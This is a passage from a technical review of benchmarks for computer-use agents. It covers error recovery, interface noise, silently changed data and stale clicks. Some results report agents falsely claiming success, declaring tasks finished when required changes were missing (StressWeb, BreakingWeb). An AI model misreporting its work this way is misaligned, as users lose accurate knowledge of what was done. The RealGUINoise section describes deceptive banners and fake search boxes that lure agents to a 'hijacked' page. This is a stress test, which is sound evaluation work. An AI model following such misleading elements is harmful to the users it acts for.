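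The team fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 800,000 of the resulting steps, 80,000 of which showed the agent reflecting on an error. The larger model, RoTS-32B, scored 49.7% at depth 0 and 33.2% at depth 5. Its lead over OpenCUA-32B grew from 4.2 points to 7.3, so it seems to have learned something about recovery beyond general skill. On ordinary OSWorld tasks, it averaged 47.4% and solved 33.8% of tasks in all four runs, while OpenCUA-32B averaged 34.1% and solved 15.5% in all four.

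Training on agents' errors helped much more than training on people's errors. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 training steps, a model trained on human demonstrations without reflection succeeded after an error 10.4% of the time. Replacing a tenth of the data with people's reflections on their own mistakes raised this to 11.5%, while reflections on agents' mistakes raised it to 19.5%.

Too many reflective steps in the training data made the agent less successful. According to the conference slides for *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, success on OSWorld was 17.1% with no reflective steps, 21.4% with 10% and 14.8% with 30%. Even the finished model sometimes tried to correct mistakes it had not made. In one shopping task, a page loaded only partly, and the agent assumed that it had opened the wrong page and went back twice when it should have waited. Training an agent to look for its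 own errors can thus make it worse at handling outside interruptions.

### When the error is out of sight

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the test from five steps to 25 and included newer models. The researchers collected 619 failures on long desktop tasks, most of them involving several applications, and had six models continue from their own failed runs. GPT-5.5 recovered in 21.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. These figures are low partly because each model was tested only on tasks it had already failed. GPT-5.5 normally completed 85.0% of the set.

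Execution slips, such as a misplaced click, began 19% of the failures. The rest came from misreading information, planning badly, or stopping at the wrong time. But when the agent took over immediately after the error, 33 of the 48 unaided recoveries were from execution slips. No agent recovered from a planning error without help.

Telling GPT-5.5 that there was an error somewhere raised its recovery rate to 27.5%, and telling it the error's location and type raised the rate to 42.0%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 30.2% and 41.0%. Finding the error is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but both models still failed more than half the time when told its location and type.

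No model recovered at depth 25. Hu and colleagues attribute this largely to memory, because their agents saw only the 20 most recent screenshots, which no longer included the one showing the error. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because recoveries were already rare at depth 20. The published percentages there amount to about five recoveries in 247 cases, so none in 180 cases at depth 25 is a small change in absolute terms.

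Hu and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.33% by fine-tuning it on 8,577 verified recoveries from other tasks, though it still never recovered at depths of 20 or more. A similar amount of training on successful runs alone improved the model's ordinary success rate but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Gan and colleagues found something similar when they trained without traps.

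### Getting back to an earlier state

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) found that agents that call software functions instead of using a screen can complete a task and still leave damage behind. In one set of everyday app tasks, 40 of 84 successful continuations left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, requiring the agent to return the computer to the state it was in before the error. Their October 2026 test is called ReTrace.

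1. An agent completes a task in OSWorld or its Windows counterpart, WindowsAgentArena. The researchers replay its actions three times and keep the run only if every replay succeeds.
2. They choose a step as the target state. From there, the same model receives instructions to go off course, usually for one step in the short version of the test and for up to five in the long one.
3. The agent tries to recover within a fixed number of steps.
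4. The researchers replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts only if these complete the task and the recovered screen closely matches the target.

The replay can reveal damage that a screenshot would not, such as a changed setting in a hidden file. ReTrace's errors are less realistic than GUI-RobustEval's, because a model instructed to make an error may not have misunderstood anything. Dokme and colleagues likewise classify GUI-RobustEval's errors as natural and ReTrace's as injected.

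When the agents simply continued with their task, they rarely restored the earlier state. Given at most two steps on OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored it in 27.0% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 17.9%, and EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, in 0.9%. Explicit instructions to return to the target state raised success by an average of 17.86 points across the two sets of tasks. Bang and colleagues conclude that the models have the ability but seldom use it on their own.

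However, the low scores without instructions don't show that the agents were stuck. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell to 6.4% when it had ten steps instead of two. An agent that undoes the error and then carries on with its task will have moved past the target state by the time the test checks, so ReTrace may count this sensible behaviour as a failure.

The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. When ReTrace and GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts on whether a recovery had succeeded, human judges agreed with ReTrace's verdict in only 54% of 50 sampled cases.

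Bang and colleagues also added explicit recovery to full OSWorld runs. When a detector found an error, the same model received instructions to return to an earlier state before continuing. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 39.4% to between 40.2% and 44.3%, depending on how much history it received. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 17.3% to 15.7% and EvoCUA-32B from 54.9% to 51.6%. Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the two declines fit what they saw in individual runs, where an agent that failed to go back ended up on an unexpected screen and continued as if it had succeeded.

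## RealGUINoise and StressWeb: completion, safety and path under interface noise

The benchmarks described so far mostly measure whether the agent completes its task, but an agent can complete a task even after clicking on a fake search box or taking a long detour. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) therefore records whether the agent finished, whether it did anything unsafe on the way, and how much its path changed. The benchmark has 207 tasks, 172 on web pages and 35 on Android phones. The agents attempted each task with and without noise, which in this paper includes both scene variation and runtime anomalies.

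### Noise built into pages and apps

The web tasks use saved copies of real sites, including Google, the BBC, Amazon and YouTube. Wu and colleagues saved each page with its styling and scripts, removed the security settings that would block added code, and used a program to insert the disturbance. For phones, they edited the source code of five open-source apps, including a weather app and a video player, and compiled separate versions with the noise built in. A pop-up in RealGUINoise is a working part of the page, whereas AgentHijack only draws its pop-up onto the screenshot.

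Because a saved page has no shop or search engine behind it, an action such as "Place Order" often leads to an error or an empty page even without noise. The scoring therefore ignores whatever happens after the right action. The agent isn't told this and may respond to the error by trying something else, so even the runs without added noise are not entirely free of disturbances.

Wu and colleagues sort the noise into four categories.

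| Category | What it affects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | What the agent sees | Tiny text, blur, inverted colours, cookie banners |
| Temporal | When information becomes available | Slow loading, sudden redirects, incoming calls |
| Behavioral | How the interface responds | Captchas, sideways scrolling, menus that open on hover |
| Logical | What the content seems to mean | Dialect, misleading labels |

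RealGUINoise reports 42 types of noise, but its appendix lists 39 for the web and seven for phones. The total of 42 may count a type only once if it occurs on both platforms.

Seven agent frameworks attempted the tasks. A framework is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other six ran on GPT-5.5. Of those six, Browser-Use, OpenManus, Self-Operating Computer and WebVoyager worked on the web, and Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent worked on phones. Each agent had three attempts per condition, with at most ten steps per attempt.

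### The Action Difference Rate

Completion is Pass@3, as in AnTrap. Safety is the share of runs in which the agent did nothing unsafe. The third measure, the Action Difference Rate (ADR), compares the agent's path under noise with its path on the undisturbed version. It counts the edits needed to turn one path into the other and divides them by the length of the undisturbed path:

ADR = (S + D + I) / N

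S is the number of substituted steps, D the number of steps missing from the noisy path, I the number of extra steps in it, and N the number of steps in the undisturbed path. Speech recognition researchers use the same formula to measure word errors in a transcript.

Suppose an agent has to look up when a train leaves for Leeds. In the noisy run, it first clicks on a banner.

| Undisturbed path | Noisy path | Edit |
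|---|---|---|
| – | Click the banner | Extra step |
| – | Go back | Extra step |
| Type "Leeds" | Type "Leeds" | None |
| Click Search | Click Search | None |
| Open the first result | Open the second result | Substitution |
| Report the time from that page | Report the same time from the other page | Substitution |

The ADR is (2 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1. The last row counts as a substitution because a step consists of the screen before the action, the action, and the screen after it. A more lenient judge might treat the two pages as equivalent and get 0.75 or less.

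This agent had an ADR of 1 even though it gave the right answer after one wrong click and one different choice of link. An agent that did nothing would also score 1, because it would miss every step of the undisturbed path.

### Completion under noise

Every agent completed fewer tasks with noise. The relative decline in Pass@3 ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent. The table gives the results for four of the agents, all running on GPT-5.5.

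| Agent | Pass@3 without noise (%) | Pass@3 with noise (%) | Net drop (points) | Relative decline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | 85.6 | 71.4 | 14.2 | 16.6 |
| WebVoyager | 31.3 | 17.9 | 13.4 | 42.9 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 40.0 | 25.7 | 14.3 | 35.8 |
| AppAgent | 40.0 | 8.6 | 31.4 | 78.6 |

Self-Operating Computer, WebVoyager and Mobile-Agent-E lost almost the same number of percentage points. Their relative declines differ mainly because they started from different levels, so WebVoyager's 42.9% relative decline is weak evidence that it handles noise worse than Self-Operating Computer.

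The phone results come from only 35 tasks. AppAgent went from 14 solved tasks to 3, and Mobile-Agent-E from 14 to 9. AppAgent's decline is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if it failed all 14 tasks it had originally solved and solved three others, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.01. Mobile-Agent-E's decline is not significant even if it failed five tasks it had originally solved and solved no new ones (p = 0.06).

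The web scores are harder to check because neither Self-Operating Computer's nor WebVoyager's percentages correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 172. Wu and colleagues refer to "compatible" pairs of agents and tasks, so some agents may have attempted fewer tasks.

### Safety without an attacker

Claude Computer Use did nothing unsafe in 98.6% of its runs without noise and 78.6% with noise, the largest drop among the web agents. Both phone agents scored 100% without noise, but with noise Mobile-Agent-E fell to 80.0% and AppAgent to 54.3%.

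These figures depend on what counts as unsafe. For each task, Wu and colleagues listed unsafe actions and consequences. Some of the noise leads to a page with the words "You are hijacked!", which stands in for real harm. In one example, an agent typed its query into a pop-up search box the benchmark had added to a Google page, landed on the hijacked page and went back. A run like this counts as unsafe even if the agent recovers, just as a run with several serious mistakes does.

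Part of the drop comes from the test design, because undisturbed pages contain no fake search box and no route to the hijacked page, which gives the agent far fewer chances to do something unsafe. The drop shows that agents often click on misleading elements when a page has them, but not that blurred text or slow loading makes agents act less safely, and Wu and colleagues do not report safety by type of noise. They call some of the noise "deception-adjacent", though none of it adapts to a particular agent as an attacker might.

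### Different paths to the same result

The average ADR ranged from 0.79 for AppAgent to 1.34 for Self-Operating Computer. Self-Operating Computer also completed the most tasks under noise, and AppAgent the fewest. Wu and colleagues suggest that Self-Operating Computer kept correcting itself and taking detours, while AppAgent may have given up early. A low ADR therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent is robust.

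When an agent succeeded both with and without noise, the average ADR was still 0.81. Some of this would occur even without noise, because agents rarely take exactly the same path twice. Wu and colleagues ran every task three times without noise but don't report the ADR between those runs.

Text shadows give a rough idea of the missing baseline, because they should hardly affect an agent's path. Successful pairs with shadows had an ADR of 0.24, compared with 1.60 for pop-ups with a very small close button. If 0.24 is close to ordinary variation, most of the 0.81 comes from the noise. But each type of noise has only about five tasks, and the pairs with shadows may have involved easy tasks with little room for variation.

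### Pop-ups filed under visual noise

Temporal noise lowered Pass@3 by 35.3% in relative terms, logical noise by 26.7%, behavioral noise by 23.1% and visual noise by 16.0%. These categories don't match the distinction between runtime anomalies and scene variation, so the results don't show that runtime anomalies do more harm.

Like AgentHijack, RealGUINoise groups pop-ups with changes in appearance. Its visual category includes cookie banners, full-screen promotions, videos that cover the page and pop-ups with tiny close buttons. An agent may have to remove these before it can continue, which makes them closer to anomalies. Behavioral noise includes sideways scrolling and hover menus. These are permanent features of a page's layout, so they are closer to scene variation.

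A full regrouping would need results for every type of noise, but Wu and colleagues give only a few. Blur and a washed-out night mode had almost no effect on completion. Incoming calls, notifications and a second web page embedded in the first reduced it by up to 100%. The embedded page belongs to the visual category, so that category includes at least one very harmful type even though its average decline is low.

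The 35 phone tasks cover seven types and five apps, which works out at five tasks per type. The published percentages then give the following numbers of solved tasks.

| Phone noise | Tasks | AppAgent | Mobile-Agent-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmed screen, smaller text, rotated screen, full-screen promotion | 20 | 8 → 3 | 8 → 7 |
| Incoming call, notification, keyboard | 15 | 6 → 0 | 6 → 2 |

Three of the four types in the first row are clearly scene variation. Together the two agents kept 10 of 16 successes in that row and only 2 of 12 in the second. This supports the idea that interruptions do more harm, at least for these two agents. However, the call screen in the paper's example is labelled as an emergency and urges the user to answer, so the test may partly measure whether an agent follows text on the screen.

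Grouping anomalies differently can reverse their ranking by harm. In a preliminary test on recorded phone tasks, Kang and colleagues grouped pop-ups and notifications as overlays, which lowered success by more than 20 points on average, compared with about 10 for black screens and freezing. Pop-ups are therefore in the most harmful group in that test but in the least harmful category in RealGUINoise.

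### Agents that read the page's code

Wu and colleagues also compared agents by how they choose a target. Under visual noise, completion fell by a relative 6.6% to 12.5% for the three agents that predict screen coordinates, and by 20.0% to 62.5% for the three that pick an element from a list, such as one built from the page's code. OpenApps suggested the opposite, because a dark theme there hurt only the agent without the accessibility tree.

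The method of injection may explain the difference. A dark theme leaves the list of elements unchanged, but an embedded page or a cookie banner adds entries to it. OpenManus, which received no screenshots, declined by only 6.2%, so reading the code is not always a disadvantage. The frameworks differ in many other ways, and Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory.

### A step limit and a GPT-5.5 judge

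The ten-step limit leaves agents little time to recover. In one shopping task, the agent clicked on a deceptive banner, landed on the hijacked page, searched the page's source code for "white dress", returned to the shop and entered the search, but then ran out of steps. A higher limit might have turned this failure into a success with a high ADR. In the pilot study, people completed every noisy task within ten steps, but they probably made fewer detours.

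The limit also keeps the tasks short, which could understate the harm from noise. With disturbances added, Kang and colleagues found success rates above 91% on tasks of fewer than five steps and about 50% on tasks of more than 15. Longer tasks are harder anyway, so the disturbances explain only part of that gap.

GPT-5.5 judged completion, safety and ADR for every run, including those of the six agents that use GPT-5.5, so it might have overlooked mistakes that it would make itself. Wu and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators and found 94.44% agreement on completion and 97.22% on safety. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.88 for completion and 0.84 for safety.

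The agreement is good, but the sample was probably small. The published figures exactly fit a sample of 36 runs, with two disagreements about completion and one about safety. With a sample of that size, the true rate of agreement on completion could be anywhere from about 81% to 99%. The kappa for safety implies that only three or four runs were unsafe, too few to show how well GPT-5.5 recognizes unsafe behaviour. The annotators were also members of the research team.

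A judge that is equally lenient in both conditions would affect the measured decline only slightly, but it could still distort a comparison between Claude Computer Use and the other agents. GPT-5.5's input also includes the type of noise, which reveals which runs were disturbed. The only check on ADR was whether it correctly counted edits in paths that people had deliberately altered.

### StressWeb: disturbances by stage

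*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tests agents on 149 tasks across ten generated websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. Because the team built the websites themselves, they could score agents with scripts instead of using a model as judge. The scripts check the page after each action for checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. The main score is the share of checkpoints passed, so an agent can earn credit without finishing a task.

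Each disturbance affects one of three stages: seeing the page, choosing an action, or carrying it out. Testers can adjust how far elements move, how much clutter the page's code contains, and how often actions fail or pop-ups appear. Bai and colleagues report results for one moderate setting, in which each action has a 0.35 probability of failing. The table gives averages for eight models, calculated from the published scores.

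| Setting | Stage | Checkpoints passed (%) | Net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | – | 53.9 | – |
| Cluttered page code | Seeing | 49.9 | 4.0 |
| Resized, rotated and shifted elements | Seeing | 45.8 | 8.1 |
| Randomly failing actions | Carrying out | 46.2 | 7.7 |
| Pop-ups | Carrying out | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Double click needed, with a notice | Choosing | 31.3 | 22.6 |
| Double click needed, without a notice | Choosing | 26.2 | 27.7 |

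On average, changed layouts and failing actions did about equal harm, and pop-ups did slightly more. As in AgentHijack, the ranking depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 13.4 points to changed layouts and 12.7 to pop-ups, while GPT-5.2 lost 6.4 to changed layouts and 15.7 to pop-ups. The agents also received the page's code, which may have reduced the effect of the visual changes.

The double-click rule was by far the most harmful. It changes the transition function T so that a single click on certain elements only selects them. This is neither scene variation nor a runtime anomaly, because the page looks normal and nothing interrupts the agent. An agent can discover the rule only by noticing that its click didn't have the usual effect.

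Most agents didn't. In 96% of runs under this rule, the agent took the same action twice in a row, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. A notice on the page explaining the rule helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by about ten points but GLM-4.6V by only 0.3. The published prompt has examples of clicking and typing but none of double-clicking, so some models may also have struggled with the command.

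Computer science students passed every checkpoint in every setting. They needed 7.0 steps on average without a disturbance and 10.3 when actions failed at random. If each step works 65% of the time, a seven-step task takes about 7 / 0.65 = 10.8 steps, so the students seem to have just repeated the actions that failed.

Without disturbances, the models did surprisingly poorly by comparison. They passed about half the checkpoints and took between 49 and 80 steps, and 58% of their runs already contained repeated actions. The older o4-mini also scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that the software connecting the models to the websites caused some of the problems. Bai and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

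Agents also claimed more successes than they achieved, even on undisturbed pages. Under the double-click rule, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many as they achieved.

### VenusBench-Mobile: a dark theme, a tablet and an incoming call

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, April 2026), a live phone benchmark, covers both kinds of disturbance in separate sets of tasks. In the noise set, an incoming call, an app crash, a failed operation or a pop-up interrupts the agent. Gemini 3 Pro, with a separate model to find click positions, completed 75.0% of these tasks but only 36.9% of the benchmark overall.

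This doesn't mean that interruptions are easy to handle, because the noise tasks are adapted from AndroidWorld, which is much easier than the rest of the benchmark. Gong and colleagues also report no results for the same tasks without noise, and judging by the percentages, there are only 16 noise tasks.

The other set has 20 tasks in five versions: the original, a Chinese instruction, a reworded English instruction, a dark theme and a tablet in landscape format. Gemini 3 Pro completed all five versions of only 15% of the tasks, and six of the nine agents with published scores did not complete all five versions of any task. Gong and colleagues describe this as near-zero success under environment variations, which is misleading because the nine agents' average success rate was 19.4% on both the original and dark-theme versions, 20.0% with reworded instructions, 18.9% in Chinese and 11.1% on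 the tablet.

Only the tablet clearly lowered the average. The low share of tasks solved in all five versions comes partly from low success on the original tasks and partly from run-to-run randomness.

### Newer models and false success messages

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in September 2026. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 pairs of tasks on seven websites that the researchers run themselves. The score depends on the data stored on the site at the end, so an agent that changes only four of five required emails fails, even if it reports success. The disturbances include slow responses, server errors, ignored clicks, decoy records and false "Saved" messages.

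The table shows the share of tasks completed, in percent, for four of the six main agents, which read the page's code as text.

| Model | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 44.5 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 35.1 | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5 | 31.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 28.1 | 22.2 |

The six agents lost an average of 22.9 points. On a subset of 140 tasks, people lost 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 when they repeated the task. Yin and colleagues report that each agent failed between 40% and 68% of the tasks it had solved undisturbed. Like the Robust Success Rate in D-GARA, that figure partly reflects run-to-run randomness.

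In 75% of the failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. False success messages were especially disruptive. When the site reported that it had saved a change but left the stored data as they were, the agents failed 70% of the tasks. Reloading the page would have shown that the change had not been saved.

Disturbances that mainly required waiting or retrying were among the least harmful, whereas temporal noise was the most harmful in RealGUINoise. Wu and colleagues' temporal category also includes calls and redirects, and their agents had only ten steps, compared with 40 actions in BreakingWeb.

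### When the data change

A page that looks and works normally can still mislead an agent if its data change during the task. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with Claude Opus 5, which had to book a clinic appointment. After the agent had seen where a session would be held, the location changed in the clinic's records without notice. This is a runtime anomaly, because the right booking may now be a different one, but it isn't interface noise.

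Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when it received no further information. A reminder to check the location, with a link to the record, raised this to 2 of 16. When the confirmation page showed the new location, the agent booked correctly in 15. People might also miss a silent change to something they had just read, but the result with the reminder is more worrying because the agent was told to check and still failed in 14 tasks.

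The same model did much better with insurance claims, where the reimbursement limit changed during the task. The correct payment is the claim minus the deductible (the part the customer pays), or the current limit if that is lower. For a claim of $900 with a deductible of $100, a drop in the limit from $1,000 to $600 reduces the correct payment from $800 to $600. Claude Opus 5 checked the limit again on its own and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right without help and nine when the approval page showed the current policy.

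These samples are small, but Kadu and colleagues tested the benchmark unusually carefully. Before any agent ran, scripts confirmed that the change happened once and at the right moment, that the task was still solvable, and that the scoring distinguished correct from incorrect behaviour. They also tested the scoring system on deliberately corrupted records. The system caught 25 of the 39 that outsiders had generated, while simple checks of the logs caught four.

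## Dialogs that appear after the screenshot and before the click

In most robustness tests, the agent sees the anomaly before it chooses an action. Chen and colleagues describe how D-GARA opens a dialog and then takes a new screenshot for the agent. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) notes that in both GUI-Robust and D-GARA the state of the task stays fully observable at each step. In ordinary use, a dialog can also open after the screenshot, while the model is still choosing an action, and the click may then land on the dialog.

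Such a click is a stale action, one that was valid on the screen the agent observed but is invalid on the screen it reaches. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, define this with a function v(a, s), which is 1 if action a is valid on screen s and 0 if it isn't. If the agent observed screen o and its action arrives on screen s, the action is stale when

v(a, o) > v(a, s)

This requires the first value to be 1 and the second to be 0. A click that was wrong from the start is therefore not stale, because the mistake came from the model rather than the change on the screen.

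### How long the delay lasts

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between screenshot and action on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59, and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Because there were only ten tasks, the true average could be from about 4 to 9 seconds. The delay also varies widely between models. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) found that a single call to Grok-4 took between 80 and 180 seconds.

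A simple estimate shows how often a dialog might open during the delay. If dialogs open at random at an average rate of r per second, the chance of at least one during a delay of d seconds is

P = 1 − exp(−rd)

If a dialog appears every ten minutes on average, r = 1/600 per second. With d = 6.51 seconds, the chance that a dialog appears between the screenshot and the click is 1 − exp(−0.01085), or about 1.1% per action. Over a task with 20 actions, the delays add up to 130 seconds, and the chance of at least one such dialog is about 20%. With 100 actions, it is 66%.

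The rate of one dialog every ten minutes is only an illustration. Many real dialogs open in response to something the agent has just done, such as saving a file, rather than at random, and may be open by the next screenshot. A notification in an empty corner of the screen also doesn't make a click invalid.

Events unrelated to the agent's actions, however, are most likely to occur during the delay between the screenshot and the action. In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs, an ordinary agent built on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash took 666 seconds per task on average, and the model spent 469 of them generating its answers. About 70% of randomly timed dialogs would therefore open during this delay, and D-GARA's order of events covers only the remaining 30%. A tester could cover both cases by opening the dialog a second or two after the screenshot in some of the runs.

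### Paused and live interfaces

In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested what happens when the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. Their November 2026 test bed, ChronotopeGym, has five short tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearing Notification | Click a temporary button | The button disappears after 1 to 16 seconds |
| Moving Balloon | Click a balloon | The balloon drifts or jumps |
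| Expiring Authenticator Code | Type the four-digit code on the screen | A new code replaces the old one after 2 seconds |
| Displaced Button | Click "Continue" | A banner appears after 2 seconds and pushes the button down |
| Reversing Trading Signal | Buy, sell or wait, following a fixed rule | A buy signal turns into a sell signal |

Displaced Button comes closest to an ordinary pop-up, because an agent that clicks the button's old position hits the banner. No task has a dialog that covers the target and that the agent must close before continuing.

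Chen and Wang ran the tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the task stops while the model works, and in Live it continues. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in Live, but an answer that was right for the first screen still counts as correct. A drop in performance from Paused to Replay would mean that the changing screenshots confuse the agent, while a drop from Replay to Live means that the change has made its answer invalid.

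An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial. Its response took 5.3 seconds, but the button disappeared after 4. Its success also fell from 100% to 0% on Moving Balloon and Reversing Trading Signal, even though it answered before the deadline. It clicked where the balloon had been and followed a signal that had since reversed.

These all-or-nothing results partly reflect the design of the test. The changes occur while the model is responding, and Chen and Wang ran further tests only on agents that had passed the Paused version. The results therefore show how a correct decision can fail, but not how often this happens in everyday software.

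Few benchmarks measure how agents handle a dialog that appears between the screenshot and the click. In Chen and Wang's table of 21 earlier GUI benchmarks, a late action can lower the score in only four. One is DynaCU-Bench, Li and Shi's set of 100 web tasks in which the page changes or plays sound.

One advantage of pausing is that the score doesn't depend on the speed of the model's server. Grok-4 completed 4% of the DynaCU-Bench tasks with ordinary screenshots, while a faster variant completed 19%. Researchers can't tell from a live score alone whether a weak result comes from poor decisions or slow ones. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark based on a bomb-defusal game, therefore has one mode in which the bomb's clock keeps running while the models write and another in which it stops.

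### Four causes of failure

Chen and Wang record four events in each response: the screen changes, a new observation arrives, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. The order of these events shows what caused a failure.

| Cause | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The relevant evidence disappeared before the agent observed it | Watching the screen while the model works |
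| Stale | A newer observation was available before the decision became final, but the agent used an older one | Letting new observations change a pending action |
| Invalidated | The action was right when it became final, but the screen changed before it arrived | Delivering the action faster |
| Late | The action arrived after the opportunity had closed | Responding faster |

Chen and Wang use "stale" more narrowly than Su and colleagues do. When an agent clicks on a dialog that opened after its decision became final, Chen and Wang call the click "invalidated", but it is also stale under Su and colleagues' definition.

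They then compared three ways to handle a change that happens while the model is working. The agent can keep its original action, restart the model with a newer screenshot, or update only the click position or the typed code. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
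| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and stops | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushes the button down | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Updating takes about a thousandth of a second, whereas restarting can add as much as 6.1 seconds. Chen and Wang say this delay is why restarting fails with a drifting balloon. The explanation seems incomplete, because the restarted model works from a newer screenshot. If the model takes as long as before, the balloon should drift no further during the second attempt than during the first. Repeated restarts might be part of the reason, because the rule restarts the model when the balloon has moved six pixels. At the slower speed, that takes three seconds, which is probably less time than the model needs to answer.

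A dialog usually opens once and stays open, so it resembles the jump more than the drift, and restarting should work. If the dialog covers the Submit button, updating the position would not be enough, because the agent first has to decide what to do about the dialog. Reversing Trading Signal also requires a new decision, not just new coordinates.

Chen and Wang acknowledge that the updates are also specific to each task. The perfect scores show that newer information can keep a pending action from failing, but not that a general-purpose agent would identify which information to replace.

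A shorter delay makes a dialog less likely to open before the click. Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, took 85.5% less time to respond than Agent S3, an existing agent framework, with the same 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the reduction came from having the model write less text. The same reduction would cut Xu's average delay from 6.51 seconds to 0.94, and the chance of a dialog opening during it from 1.1% to about 0.16%.

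*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that prepared several possible responses while nothing was happening on the screen. When a prompt appeared, the model only had to pick the matching response. With prompts that lasted 0.65 seconds, this raised success from 21 to 33 out of 42 trials, but the model knew that the prompt would require one of three keys. The method might suit predictable interruptions, such as cookie notices, but it can't prepare the model for a dialog it doesn't anticipate.

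### NightWatch

Xu's general defence is to check the screen again immediately before each click and cancel the click if something has changed. NightWatch, which Su and colleagues presented in November 2026, extends this idea to the agent's whole working cycle. It samples the screen ten times a second. When enough pixels change, it uses a small model (0.8 billion parameters) to answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the click target is still there. Each answer comes with a probability, and NightWatch applies fixed thresholds to decide whether to intervene.

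1. While the main model is working, NightWatch interrupts it if a new dialog, an error or a different page has probably appeared (a probability of at least 0.5). The main model starts again from the current screen.
2. Just before a click, NightWatch discards it if the target has probably gone, changed or disappeared behind something, or if a new dialog has opened (at least 0.8). The main model starts again here too.
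3. After an action, NightWatch wakes the agent once the screen seems to have settled (at least 0.99), which replaces the usual fixed wait.

The small model never chooses the agent's actions. It also differs from the observer that Sun and colleagues added to their agent, because that observer describes a change only after the step is over.

In one test, the agent had to hit a mole that kept moving between holes. It saw the mole in the centre hole and prepared a click there, but the mole had moved by the time the click was ready, almost five seconds later. NightWatch discarded the click, and the agent hit the mole in its new hole. The agent solved this task in all three runs with NightWatch and in none without it.

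### Results and costs

Su and colleagues ran 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks and the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't need sound, three times each. They compared NightWatch with an ordinary agent that waits a fixed time after each action, with Xu's check before each click, and with Li and Shi's method, which saves extra frames between screenshots and gives them to the model at the next step. Those frames can show the model a dialog that has since disappeared, but they can't stop a click the model has already issued. The table shows the results with MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

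| Method | OSWorld success (%) | Seconds per OSWorld task | Of which outside the main model | Model cost per OSWorld task (US cents) | DynaCU-Bench success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed waits | 66.3 | 666 | 197 | 2.10 | 39.5 |
| Extra frames | 63.0 | 789 | 266 | 3.18 | 37.4 |
| Check before each click | 67.3 | 701 | 219 | 2.21 | 33.3 |
| NightWatch | 68.0 | 615 | 133 | 2.16 | 44.2 |

NightWatch's clearest benefit is speed. It cut the time spent outside the main model by 33% and the total time by 8%. Interrupted or discarded answers took up just 2.5 seconds per task. The main model's cost rose by only 3%, but the cost column leaves out the separate graphics processor that NightWatch's small model needs.

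The OSWorld results provide little evidence about dialogs, though. NightWatch interrupted the model about once in every two tasks and discarded a click about once in every 33 tasks, so most of the saving came from waking the agent sooner. The difference between the success rates, 66.3% and 68.0%, is well within the variation between runs.

On DynaCU-Bench, the gain of 4.7 points amounts to about two tasks out of 49. With Qwen3.8-27B as the main model, both versions scored 34.7%. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the fixed-wait agent in their own software, it scored 33.3%, six points below the original. Chance or small differences in the software can therefore change the score by more than the reported gain.

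There is better evidence that discarding clicks works as intended. When Su and colleagues turned this off on DynaCU-Bench, the share of clicks and other targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. The success rate fell from 44.2% to 36.1%, although some of that drop could again be due to chance.

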